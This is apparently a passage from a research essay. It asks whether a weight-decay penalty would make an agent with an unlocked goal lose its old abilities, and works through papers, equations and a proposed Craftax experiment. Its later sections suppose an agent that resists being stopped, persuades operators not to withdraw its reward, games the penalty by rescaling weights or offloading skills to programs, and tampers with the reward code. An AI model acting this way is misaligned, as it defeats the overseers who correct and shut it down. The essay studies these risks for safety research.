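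For a weight that the task does use, suppose the task loss is ½h(w − a)². Here a is the value that suits the task best, and h measures how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves away from it. The two pulls balance when h(w − a) + λw = 0, which gives

w = ha/(h + λ)

| Importance to the task (h) | Share of a that remains at λ = 1 | Share of a that remains at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 50% |
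| 0.1 | 9% | 1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Raising λ makes the penalty more selective. At λ = 1, the share of its value that the important weight keeps is ten times the share the minor weight keeps. At λ = 10 it is about 50 times, but the important weight has lost half its value. As λ rises further, both weights approach zero, and the ratio between their shares never exceeds 100, the ratio of their h values.

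The value of h depends on the training data. A weight that is essential for chess has an h of zero if the agent never plays chess during training and nothing else uses that weight.

### Which penalties produce exact zeros?

BaseThreeDee might have meant either the squared norm or the plain norm. The table compares both with a common alternative, the sum of absolute values.

| Penalty | Pull on a weight w | Can it set a single useful weight to exactly zero? |
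|---|---|---|
| Squared norm, ½λ‖w‖² | λw, weaker as the weight shrinks | No |
| Plain norm, λ‖w‖ | λw/‖w‖, which depends on the weight's share of the norm | No, but it can set all the weights to zero together |
| Sum of absolute values | λ, whatever the weight's size | Yes |

If the penalty is the sum of absolute values, the best value of a positive weight is a − λ/h, or zero if that is negative. With a = 1 and λ = 1, a weight with h = 10 settles at 0.9 and a weight with h = 0.1 goes to exactly zero. This is much closer to the clean removal of unused abilities that the proposal requires, but at λ = 10 both weights are zero.

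A penalty on the plain norm acts like a squared-norm penalty whose coefficient grows as the weights shrink, so if λ is too high, it can drive all the weights to zero. When the norm is 100, the plain penalty pulls 100 times less strongly than the squared penalty at the same λ.

### Smaller weights, same function

The norm is a poor measure of what a network can do. A ReLU unit, a common building block, passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. If the weight before the unit is 10 and the weight after it is 0.1, an input of 3 becomes 30 and then 3 again. Setting both weights to 1 also gives an output of 3. The two versions compute the same function, but their squared norms are 100.01 and 2. A penalty could therefore remove 98% of the squared norm without changing what the network computes. For this reason, *Path-SGD* (2015) proposes a measure of size that is the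 same for all such rescaled versions of a network.

Because a ReLU unit's weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output, a penalty on the squared norm can also switch off whole units. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (Parhi and Nowak, 2023) explains that when a network has minimised its penalised loss, the weights entering and leaving each ReLU unit have equal norms. The penalty on the unit then equals λ times the product of those two norms. That product also sets the size of the unit's contribution, so the penalty pulls the contribution towards zero with the same force however small it gets, just as a penalty on the sum of absolute values does to a single weight.

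This makes a multi-layer network more fragile than the table for single weights suggests. Suppose a unit has one weight on each side, the task loss is lowest when their product is 1, and h = 10. With the penalty, the best product is 0.9 at λ = 1 and zero at λ = 10. A single weight would keep half its value at λ = 10. These are theoretical optima, but *PathProx* (2022) reports that ordinary gradient descent with weight decay seldom finds solutions with many exact zeros.

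Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them to a standard size. If the weights just before such a layer halve, the layer cancels the change and the output stays the same. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) showed that a penalty on those weights doesn't make the function simpler. The penalty does change the speed of learning. When the weights halve, the slope of the loss doubles, so each step of plain gradient descent is four times as large relative to the weights. With Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adjusts its step for each weight, the relative step doubles. A developer who raised λ on these layers could end up with a network that is as capable as before and changes faster during training.

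Language models have normalisation layers too, but their final output weights have none after them, so shrinking those weights does change the model's behaviour.

A model's weight norm can also fall while the model improves. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, found that under standard weight decay, a language model's norm peaks early in training and then falls steadily while the model keeps learning. In the largest test, training with a modified decay that let the norm settle at a roughly constant value reached the same loss 30% faster.

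### Why smaller output weights make choices more random

A policy that chooses among a list of actions usually gives each action a score and picks it with a probability proportional to e^score. If there are two actions and their scores differ by 4, the policy picks the higher-scoring one 98% of the time. Halving the output weights halves the difference, and the probability falls to 88%. It is 73% at a quarter of the original weights and 50% when the weights are zero.

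This kind of shrinkage makes the agent's choices more random but doesn't change how it ranks the actions. If the agent always took its top-scoring action, its behaviour would stay the same.

Scaling the weights has a larger effect in deeper networks. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) notes that in a simple ReLU network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the outputs by c to the power κ. Halving all the weights in a four-layer network would cut the lead of 4 points to 0.25, and the policy would choose the better action only 56% of the time.

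Training pushes back, because a more decisive policy earns more reward. The earlier one-weight policy, choosing between the diamond and the lesser prize (returns of 2.2 and 1), shows where the two forces balance. If p is its probability of choosing the diamond, raising θ increases the expected return at a rate of 1.2p(1 − p), and the penalty pulls θ down at a rate of λθ. Without a penalty, the policy would come ever closer to choosing the diamond every time. With one, it settles at these probabilities:

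| λ | Probability of choosing the diamond |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 84% |
| 1 | 57% |
| 10 | 51% |

More training wouldn't help, since the policy stops changing at these points, but larger rewards would. Multiplying both returns by ten has the same effect on the balance as dividing λ by ten, although many practical algorithms rescale returns, which cancels this advantage.

### Penalties and weight decay in Adam

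Weight decay and a penalty on the squared norm are equivalent only for some training algorithms. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved that the two are equivalent for plain gradient descent once λ is adjusted for the learning rate, but that for algorithms such as Adam, no choice of λ makes them equivalent in general.

Adam divides each weight's slope by the typical recent size of that slope. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's contribution to the slope as well. If two weights are equal in size, but one has typical slopes of 10 and the other has typical slopes of 0.1, the penalty will shrink the first only a hundredth as fast as the second. Loshchilov and Hutter's alternative, AdamW, applies Adam to the task loss alone and separately shrinks every weight by the same fraction. Developers of language models commonly use AdamW.

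The difference matters for BaseThreeDee's suggestion to raise the penalty in the loss. If a weight is completely unused, its only gradient comes from the penalty and equals λw. Adam divides this gradient by its typical size, so λ cancels out and the weight shrinks at about the same speed whether λ is 1 or 10. With AdamW, raising λ from 1 to 10 makes the weight shrink ten times as fast.

### Decay towards a starting model

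Decay doesn't always pull a model towards zero. Developers often fine-tune a large model by freezing its original weights, W₀, and training a small addition known as an adapter. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes the usual form, which, leaving out a scaling factor, is

W = W₀ + BA

The matrices A and B hold far fewer numbers than W₀. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first. Weight decay on the adapter shrinks A and B, which moves the model back towards W₀. If an agent had learned to solve puzzles through an adapter, a very high λ would remove that skill and restore all the original model's abilities, which is the opposite of what BaseThreeDee wants.

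A developer can also penalise a weight's distance from a starting value w₀, using ½λ(w − w₀)². The weight then settles at (ha + λw₀)/(h + λ), or returns to w₀ if it is unused. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023), w₀ is the weight's random value before training, so unused weights lose what they learned and can learn something else. Networks trained this way kept more of their ability to learn than networks with an ordinary penalty. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) also found that this penalty worked better than the ordinary one when an image classifier continued training on a larger set of classes. If w₀ came from a capable pretrained model instead, the same penalty would protect that model's existing skills.

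### What the penalty favours in grokking

Some of the best evidence on which abilities a weight-norm penalty favours comes from "grokking", in which a small network memorises its training examples and much later, with no change in its training, begins to answer new examples correctly. Varma and colleagues studied this mainly in one-layer networks that learned addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 20 gives 7.

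One proposal is that two mechanisms, or "circuits", compete inside a network trained to do arithmetic. One memorises the training sums and the other calculates the answers. The calculating circuit takes longer to learn, but with enough training examples it needs a smaller weight norm to give equally confident answers. Weight decay, which penalises a large norm, would therefore shift the network from memorising to calculating.

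In this account, the value of λ does not determine which circuit the network ends up using. Suppose two circuits give the same answers with norms of 3 and 4. Their penalties are 4.5λ and 8λ, so the first has the smaller penalty for any λ above zero. Varma and colleagues tested this by taking networks that had learned to add perfectly and continuing to train them on only some of the sums. When the set was small enough, memorising it carried the smaller penalty, and accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero. The final accuracy was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried.

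Continued training on narrow data can destroy a general ability. A weight-norm penalty contributes to this if a narrower mechanism can do the remaining task with a smaller norm, but it favours keeping the general mechanism if that one has the smaller norm.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, as Varma and colleagues accept, because networks sometimes grok without it. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks learned to generalise without weight decay while their norms rose continuously. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) tested the norm's role by holding it at a chosen value throughout training. The networks learned to generalise at each value, but every 10% increase in the norm roughly doubled the time they took. Adding a normalisation layer altered this effect, as expected if the layer cancels changes in weight size.

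These are tiny networks with two sharply different ways of doing one task. Varma and colleagues expect realistic models to contain many circuits that vary widely in how much weight norm they need, so a penalty would be less likely to produce such a clean switch.

### Keeping the ability to learn

A network that trains for a long time on changing tasks can gradually lose its ability to learn new ones. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by training networks on a long series of image problems, each of which involved telling two kinds of object apart. Standard networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early problems. By the 2,000th, they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse. A network trained with a squared-norm penalty was still improving after 5,000 problems.

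They found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot earned reward for walking forwards, and the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. The standard algorithm adapted worse after each change, but the same algorithm with a norm penalty largely kept its ability to adapt.

The standard algorithm failed even when the friction stayed constant. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. The network's weights had kept growing, and most of its units had become dormant, meaning they hardly ever responded to any input. A norm penalty reduced the damage by keeping the weights small.

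However, Dohare and colleagues also report that the weights became so small that they "prevented the agent from committing to good behaviour". This resembles the indecisive policy in the table above. The robot sets the force at each joint instead of choosing an action from a list, but small output weights would probably have a similar effect, because they would make deliberate movements weak compared with the random variation the algorithm adds for exploration. The robot did better when a second method also reset a few of its least-used units at random.

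An agent trained with a norm penalty may therefore act less decisively but learn new tasks better than an agent trained without one. The improved learning would work against developers who wanted to confine an agent to a single harmless goal.

### Large penalties in language models

Developers usually set λ to 0.1 during pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model on text. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied λ in models with up to 4 billion weights and then fine-tuned the models on new tasks. With a standard amount of training text, pretraining loss was lowest with λ between 0.5 and 1.0. Values as high as 10 could make the models much worse.

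Higher weight decay helped most after fine-tuning. Three models with a billion weights each were trained on seven times the standard amount of text, with different decay strengths (λ). By the usual measure, pretraining loss, the default of λ = 0.1 was best. Its loss was 2.609, compared with 2.621 at λ = 0.3 and 2.706 at λ = 1.0. But after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the two models with higher decay did noticeably better.

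Han and colleagues also examined the matrices that control attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words. At λ = 1.0, the matrix that determines which words to attend to used about half as many independent directions as before. Much as with the ReLU unit, this happens because the matrix is the product of two others, and a penalty on those two can switch off whole directions of the product. In one family of models, the matrix that carries information from the attended words barely changed up to λ = 1.0. At higher values it collapsed, and performance dropped sharply. Developers who gradually raised λ might therefore see little harm, and even some benefit, until the model suddenly got much worse.

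How much weight decay a model can tolerate also depends on its data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), models trained repeatedly on the same limited text did best with λ at 1.6 or 3.2. High decay slowed their learning at first but led to a lower final loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) estimates that raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 reduces the harm from repeating data by about 70%. When the model saw the data only once, the higher value made the model worse.

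### Weight decay and forgetting

These models still work with a large λ because training constantly rewrites their weights. *Power Lines* (2025) describes the weights under AdamW as a moving average of past updates, in which older updates fade at the rate ηλ. With η = 0.0001, an update fades substantially over about 100,000 steps at λ = 0.1, 10,000 at λ = 1 and 1,000 at λ = 10. An ability can last much longer if new training data keeps renewing it.

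Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured how quickly a model forgets text it does not see again. They inserted test questions into the training text of a 124-million-weight model, some of them 144 times, then continued training on other text with four strengths of weight decay. The model's advantage on the repeated questions faded over tens of thousands of steps at λ = 0.1, but within about a hundred steps at the strongest setting.

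In each case the model forgot faster than the fading of old updates would predict, and it forgot even without weight decay. The forgetting depended partly on new text. When the later training repeatedly used the same 100 million tokens (word fragments), the model kept part of its advantage indefinitely.

The same happened in a larger model, OLMo-7B. Inserting test questions into its training data four times raised its accuracy on them by an average of 17 percentage points, and 25,000 further training steps removed 87% of that gain. Bordt and colleagues also calculated that updates from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's original training had faded almost completely by the end. The finished model could still write grammatical English, presumably because it kept learning grammar from the later text. These experiments tested answers to particular questions, and a broad skill that many tasks share may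 be much harder to remove.

Ordinary fine-tuning is usually too short for weight decay to shrink the weights much. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, an unused weight loses only 0.1% of its value in 1,000 steps, and even with λ = 10 it loses only about 10%. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that changing weight decay had only a small and inconsistent effect on the loss, whereas mixing in some of the original training text significantly reduced forgetting.

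Fine-tuning can erase abilities faster than weight decay does, by changing the model's output weights. A language model has a set of output weights for each token it can produce, and *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting in fine-tuning to them. Each training step raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all the others, including tokens that never appear in the new data. The gradients that lower these scores are tiny but tend to point in the same direction from step to step, and Adam then moves a weight by nearly η per step however small the gradient is. Weight decay at λ = 0.1 moves a weight of 0.02 by only 0.002η per step, about 500 times less. Even at λ = 10, decay would move it five times less than the new data does.

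## Would a higher penalty make the agent pursue only the unlocked goal?

A higher weight-norm penalty could help erase an agent's old abilities if developers kept training it only on the unlocked goal and those abilities used separate weights. It would mainly speed up the erasure, and it would also make the agent worse at the unlocked goal. An agent that edits its own weights might have no reason to care about the penalty. If it did care, it would keep the abilities that protect its reward, which are probably the ones developers most want to remove. Nobody appears to have published an analysis of either case, so the worked examples here are new and use invented numbers.

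### Two goals under one penalty

On the trainer reading, the developers' training program does all the shrinking. Suppose one weight serves only the agent's old goal and another serves only the unlocked goal. Both start at 1, the best value for their task. After the unlock, all the training data come from the new goal. The task loss no longer depends on the old weight, so its h is 0, while the new weight has an h of 10. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.0001, the shrinkage formulas give these results:

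| λ | Steps until the old weight falls to 1% | Share of the new weight that remains | Added loss on the new goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 460,000 | 99% | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 46,000 | 91% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 4,600 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 100 | 460 | 9% | 4.13 |

Any λ above zero eventually removes nearly all of the old weight. Raising λ from 1 to 10 removes it ten times as fast, but makes the added loss on the new goal about 30 times as large. Developers who could run 46,000 steps would do better to leave λ at 1.

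The trainers would do better still to raise the penalty temporarily. If they set λ to 10 for 4,600 steps and then to zero, the new weight would recover half of its remaining shortfall every 693 steps. The old weight would stay at 1%, because nothing in the training data would increase it. BaseThreeDee doesn't mention lowering the penalty again, but this is probably the best version of the trainer reading. A temporary increase is riskier in a network with several layers, where λ = 10 pushes a ReLU unit with the same h towards zero. If the weights on both sides of the unit reach exactly zero, neither can grow back, because the slope for each is proportional to the other.

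Shrinking a weight to 1% of its old size also doesn't remove it completely. If all the old-goal weights shrink by the same factor, they keep their signs and proportions, so somebody who knew which weights they were could restore the ability by multiplying them by 100. Further training on the old task might also restore it, even if nobody knew which weights they were.

### When would the penalty have any effect?

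The calculation assumes that training continues after the unlock, but *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) describes deployed models as largely static. Raising λ has no effect on a model that is no longer being trained.

Even during training, rounding can cancel the penalty. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Shenfeld and colleagues found that rounding erased many of the small updates in reinforcement learning, and it can erase weight decay in the same way. At a learning rate of 0.00001, λ = 10 would shrink an unused weight by 0.01% per step, but the next smaller number in bfloat16 is at least 0.4% away, so the computer would round the weight back to its old value every time. The penalty would have no effect unless λ were about 200 or more. Developers can avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights.

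The calculation also assumes that the training data come only from the new goal. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data, so this assumption holds once the agent pursues only the unlocked goal. But training then preserves every skill that helps with that goal. If an agent earns more reward by acquiring more computers to solve hash puzzles faster, training will make it better at acquiring computers.

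A higher penalty does help to weaken skills that the agent uses only occasionally, because raising λ shrinks weights with a small h by a larger proportion. Dealing with interruptions might be one such skill if operators rarely interrupted the agent during training.

An agent that understood the training process could resist weight decay. A policy gradient algorithm reinforces whatever the agent did before it received reward, including actions that did not help earn it. The agent could therefore keep its chess weights in use by working through a chess problem before each hash puzzle, which would not require access to its weights. No experiment has shown an agent doing this to resist weight decay.

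### Do different goals use different weights?

The two-goal calculation gives each goal its own weight. In a real network, the old and new goals may share weights. If they do, the penalty cannot remove one goal without damaging the other.

*Searching for Goals* gives some evidence on this from Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps to complete achievements such as making tools and fighting monsters. The researchers first looked for the agent's current goal in its internal activity. Simple classifiers given this activity could often predict what the agent would do next, but they did just as well when given the agent's view of the game instead, so there was no sign that the agent represented its goals separately.

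The researchers then trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each with a different reward. One was rewarded only for killing cows, another only for making torches, and another only for placing stone on water. A penalty on weight changes discouraged unnecessary changes. The researchers ranked the weights in each copy by how much they had changed, then transplanted the most changed weights into the original agent.

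Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to earn as much of the new reward as the fully retrained copy. When the researchers transplanted the weights for two goals together, the agent mostly pursued both. Some of the sets of weights overlapped, especially for similar goals such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons.

These results suggest that a small set of weights can determine which goal an agent pursues. However, they show how little must change to add a goal, and removing one may require a different amount of change. The researchers measured how well the altered agents earned the new rewards, but not how much of their old behaviour survived. The penalty on changes would also have concentrated them in fewer weights. The researchers interpret the transplanted weights as strengthening simple reflexes, because they found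 no evidence that the agent planned towards goals.

The small numbers are also a problem for the proposal. An agent that hunts cows and one that makes torches both need to move around, survive and fight, and presumably use many of the same weights to do so. If a penalty removed the old goal but left these general abilities intact, somebody could redirect the agent by changing a few thousand weights.

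### Removing one skill and keeping another

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, came closer to testing the trainer reading. They trained small networks on two families of tasks. Each task was to say whether certain digits in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. They then tried to keep the networks' ability to do the hardest task in one family while removing their ability to do its counterpart in the other.

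Deleting neurons was not enough to reliably remove the unwanted skill. The researchers ranked the neurons by how much the wanted skill depended on them and deleted the least important. Even after they had deleted as many as they could without permanently losing the wanted skill, a little more training could often bring back part of the unwanted one. The result varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

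They then trained the networks for 10,000 steps on the wanted task alone, with a weight penalty, and could not recover the unwanted skill however many neurons they deleted. This is the best evidence that a weight penalty can help to produce a narrow network, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the penalty. The networks without a penalty had only 1,000 extra training steps on the wanted task, so the longer training alone might have erased some of the unwanted skill.

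The penalty also differed from the one BaseThreeDee proposed. It took the plain norm of each neuron's weights and added these norms together. This penalty can set all of a neuron's weights to zero while leaving other neurons in use. A penalty on the whole network's norm does this less directly.

The results were less encouraging in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with a billion weights. The researchers wanted to keep its ability to predict Python code. They deleted random parts from some models and the parts least relevant to Python from others, and after some further training both kinds did equally well. Their method could apparently find no distinct set of Python neurons. They did not check whether the smaller models had lost their other skills, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether a penalty would make a language model narrow.

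### What does the penalty add to ordinary forgetting?

Retraining a network on a new task often damages its old skills even without a penalty, and may overwrite them if the old and new goals share weights. If the goals use separate weights, retraining alone doesn't change the old goal's weights, so the penalty may be the only thing that shrinks them. The penalty should therefore make the most difference where the skills are already well separated.

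Some agents forget quickly. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a simulated robot arm had to do four jobs in order: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around a wall. The arm could already do the last two, but it forgot them while learning the first two, because it could not practise them until it had done the earlier jobs. It learned no faster than an arm trained from scratch. When the researchers made the arm rehearse its old behaviour during training, it completed all four jobs 80% of the time.

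Language models seem to forget much less in reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues used it to train a model with 3 billion weights to do mathematics, answer science questions or use software tools. The model's scores on unrelated tests barely changed as it learned the new task. It forgot much more when they taught it the same tasks by having it imitate written answers. They used no weight decay in the main experiments, and adding some had no significant effect.

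They attribute the difference to the source of the training data. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it already tends to give, so its behaviour changes less. They measured this change with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new models assign to their outputs. In a small image-recognition experiment, KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

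Other researchers have found a weaker relationship. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was sometimes negative, though each comparison included only six models. None of these results suggests that developers could tell from a falling weight norm which abilities an agent had lost.

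An agent built on a language model might therefore keep nearly all its old abilities after a short period of reinforcement learning on the unlocked goal. To remove them, a weight-norm penalty would have to be much stronger than usual or act for much longer.

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested directly whether a squared-norm penalty increases forgetting. They trained small networks to draw a butterfly, then repeatedly retrained them on one part of the picture, first towards an altered version and then back to the original. A network that forgot nothing would leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

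The penalty made the networks forget more of the rest of the picture. Lehman and Stanley suggest that the easiest way to shrink the weights was to let the untrained part deteriorate, since this did not affect the training loss. But at the highest penalty they tried, λ = 0.0001, the networks could not learn the new part either, whatever the learning rate. Both effects match the two-goal calculation. However, the values of λ are not comparable between such different systems, and a network that draws a butterfly is very different from an agent.

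Older results are mixed. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) cites a large study in which weight decay increased forgetting and lowered final performance. In *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021), forgetting was broadly similar at most strengths of weight decay. It fell only at the highest setting, where the networks had learned the original task so badly that they had little to forget.

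### A more selective penalty

Developers could give each weight its own rate of decay instead of raising λ for the whole network. *Learning to Forget* (Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber, 2026) describes a method that adjusts these rates during training to reduce the error in the next prediction. In one test, a model had 5 useful weights and 15 useless ones. The method learned to shrink the useless weights by about 90% per step and the useful ones by about 2%. Its average error was 1.65, compared with 2.73 for the best single rate.

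The proposal needs this selectivity, but the method might miss the weights that matter most here, because it changes a weight's decay rate only when that weight receives input. The useless weights in the test received random inputs, so they added errors that the method could detect. If a weight that served the old goal received no input during the new task, it would add no error, and its decay rate would stay at its initial value. Developers would have to start every weight at a high decay rate and let the method lower the rate for the weights that the new goal needs.

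### If the agent does the cutting

On the self-editing reading, the agent has a reason to shrink its own weights only if the developers also subtract the penalty from its reward, or if it cares about the training loss. If they subtract the penalty from the reward, Theorem 16 no longer covers the agent, because its guarantee that changes are harmless assumes that utility does not depend on self-modification. Everitt and colleagues (2016) mention that a designer could drop this assumption to punish every self-modification, though they consider this unnecessary and point out that some modifications are useful. A weight penalty in the reward would instead reward the agent for modifying itself.

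A realistic agent with this reward would remove part of its network whenever doing so would reduce the penalty by more than the other reward it expected to lose. Suppose the unlocked goal is worth 10, and one of the agent's skills averts a 10% chance of losing that entire reward. The skill might be noticing that operators plan to withdraw the reward and talking them out of it. It is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the agent, while a leftover skill from its old task is worth only 0.05.

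| Skill | Expected reward lost by removing it | If removal saves 0.2 | If removal saves 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover from the old task | 0.05 | Removes it | Removes it |
| Protects the unlocked reward | 1 | Keeps it | Removes it |
| Earns the unlocked reward | 10 | Keeps it | Keeps it |

At the lower penalty, the agent removes the leftover skill and keeps the protective one. Developers who wanted a harmless agent would probably prefer the reverse. At ten times that penalty, the agent would remove both skills and still be able to earn the unlocked reward, so the proposal could work in principle.

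That result depends on the skills being the same size. Suppose earning the unlocked reward takes 20 parts of the network and protecting it takes one more part of the same size. If the penalty is more than about 0.48 per part, the total penalty for all 21 parts exceeds the reward of 10 they produce, and the agent does best to remove everything. At any lower penalty, it keeps the protective skill, which adds 1 to the reward. No penalty would make this agent give up the protective skill and go on earning the reward. An agent with no working network would be harmless, but developers could achieve that by deleting the weights themselves.

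A training program does not plan ahead, so it treats the protective skill differently. If nothing threatens the unlocked reward during training, the agent never uses the skill, and its weights shrink like any other unused weights. The trainer reading is therefore more promising, provided the developers do not train the agent in situations where resisting them earns more reward.

A less capable agent might misjudge the effects of its edits. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, reduced its own accuracy to zero while trying to improve itself. BaseThreeDee's agent could "lobotomize itself" in this way, but it might just as easily destroy its ability to pursue the harmless goal and remain able to pursue a dangerous one.

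### Cheaper ways to avoid the penalty

An agent with access to its weights could often reduce the penalty without losing any skills. It could rescale the weights, as in the earlier ReLU example, unless the developers chose a measure of weight size that rescaling doesn't change.

The agent could also move some of its abilities out of the network. If it can write and run programs, it could save a program that does a job its weights used to do, then remove those weights. The penalty would fall, but the agent would be as capable as before. This would be easiest for jobs that ordinary software does well, such as the hash search.

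The agent could also alter the penalty itself. Some program has to measure the weights and subtract the result from the reward. If the agent changed that program to return a norm of zero, it would avoid the whole penalty and lose nothing. This is reward tampering, and an agent that can rewrite its own weights may well have enough access to do it.

### Would the agent unlock the goal at all?

An agent that knew about the penalty in advance might decide to leave the goal locked. In the earlier example of an agent with faster hardware, the puzzle was worth 67 and ordinary work was worth 60. If the developers subtracted the higher penalty from the reward, and the agent expected to lose more than 7 in total, it would keep doing ordinary work. The developers would have to keep the penalty below that limit or make the unlocked reward larger.

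If the penalty were only in the training loss, an agent that cared only about reward would still unlock the goal, because it would receive more reward despite losing its old skills. A realistic agent that cared about its original task would refuse, because it would want to keep those skills. The proposal therefore works best on agents that seek reward for its own sake. Developers could try to keep the penalty secret from other agents, but BaseThreeDee wants the loss function to be visible.

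### An experiment that could decide the matter

Researchers could test the trainer reading with small agents in a game like Craftax. They would first train an agent on many tasks, including some in which a supervisor may stop the episode and the agent can disable the off switch. They would then offer it a new, harmless task that pays more than all the others. Once the agent had unlocked this task, they would make several copies and treat them differently:

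| Copy | Training after the unlock | Treatment of the weights | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None | None | The agent's skills at the time of the unlock |
| Retrained | New task only | No penalty | How much the agent forgets anyway |
| Penalised | New task only | A range of values of λ | What the penalty adds |
| Temporarily penalised | New task only | High λ, then zero | Whether the new skill recovers while the old ones stay lost |
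| Randomly pruned | New task only | Random weights set to zero | Whether the penalty is better than random damage |
| Mixed | New and old tasks | Same values of λ | Whether practice protects the old skills |

The randomly pruned copies should lose as much of their weight norm as the penalised ones. Because Michaud and colleagues got very different results from different starting weights, the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with perhaps 20 separately trained agents. They should use AdamW, in which raising λ speeds up the shrinkage of unused weights, and store the weights at high enough precision that small changes aren't lost to rounding.

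The main measures would be performance on the new task, performance on the old tasks, and how often the agent disabled the off switch. The experiment should compare copies that did equally well on the new task, because otherwise a penalty that ruined every skill would look successful.

A copy that scores low on an old task may still have the skill. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) warns that language models can recover skills that developers appeared to have removed, sometimes after harmless further training. The researchers should therefore retrain each copy on the old tasks and record how long it takes to relearn them. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a similar delay to measure how well unlearning has worked. A copy that had lost a skill should take about as long to relearn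 it as an agent that never had it would take to learn it.

The off-switch test should include cases where the agent would lose its unlocked reward if it were stopped. Some copies should meet the supervisor during training after the unlock, and others only in the final test. If the analysis of the trainer reading is right, the penalty should weaken resistance to being stopped mainly in the second group, which had no chance to practise it.

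The self-editing interpretation needs a different test, using a language model that can make useful changes to its own weights. The researchers would give the model access to its weights without asking it to edit them. The penalty would be part of the reward for some models and part of only the training loss for others. Some models would learn about the penalty before they could unlock the goal, and others afterwards. The researchers would record whether each model unlocked the goal and whether it then removed skills, rescaled its weights, moved work into other programs or altered the penalty. A model that acts only to maximise reward should ignore a penalty that appears only in the loss.

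The result would support the proposal if the penalised copies took longer to recover their old skills than both the retrained and the randomly pruned copies, did just as well on the new task, and stopped disabling the off switch. If they lost their old skills but kept disabling the switch, the penalty would have made the agent narrower without making it easier to stop.

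## What does the comparison with addiction capture, and what does it miss?

BaseThreeDee compared the unlocked goal to an opioid, and the comparison fits the large reward better than it fits the weight-norm penalty. Some people with an addiction give up almost everything else for a drug, much as a reward-seeking agent might abandon its task for a goal with a larger reward. The penalty is less like addiction because it changes what a network can do, while addiction mainly changes what people want.

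### Compulsion and dependence

Researchers have never settled on a definition of addiction. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) describes how early definitions attributed addiction to a lack of will and later ones to a disease. The neuroscientists George Koob and Nora Volkow call it a chronically relapsing disorder with three features: a compulsion to seek and take the drug, a loss of control over how much one takes, and distress when the drug is unavailable. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner, who use this definition in an essay comparing addicts with AI systems, add that addicts can lose interest in food, sex and their old friends. According to a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, doctors need only two signs from a longer list, within 12 months, to diagnose addiction.

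"Compulsion" may suggest that addicts have no choice at all. Holton and Berridge (2014) trace this idea to William James, who quoted an alcoholic as saying he would walk in front of a constantly firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. They add that James may have made up the quotation.

The classic animal experiment used electricity instead of a drug. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. Some rats with electrodes in certain areas pressed it hundreds of times an hour. In a later experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy, hungry rats had one hour a day to press a lever for food. When a second lever offered brain stimulation, some chose the stimulation and starved.

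In 1986, Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a region deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She found that the current could also produce erotic sensations, and she came to use the stimulator all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

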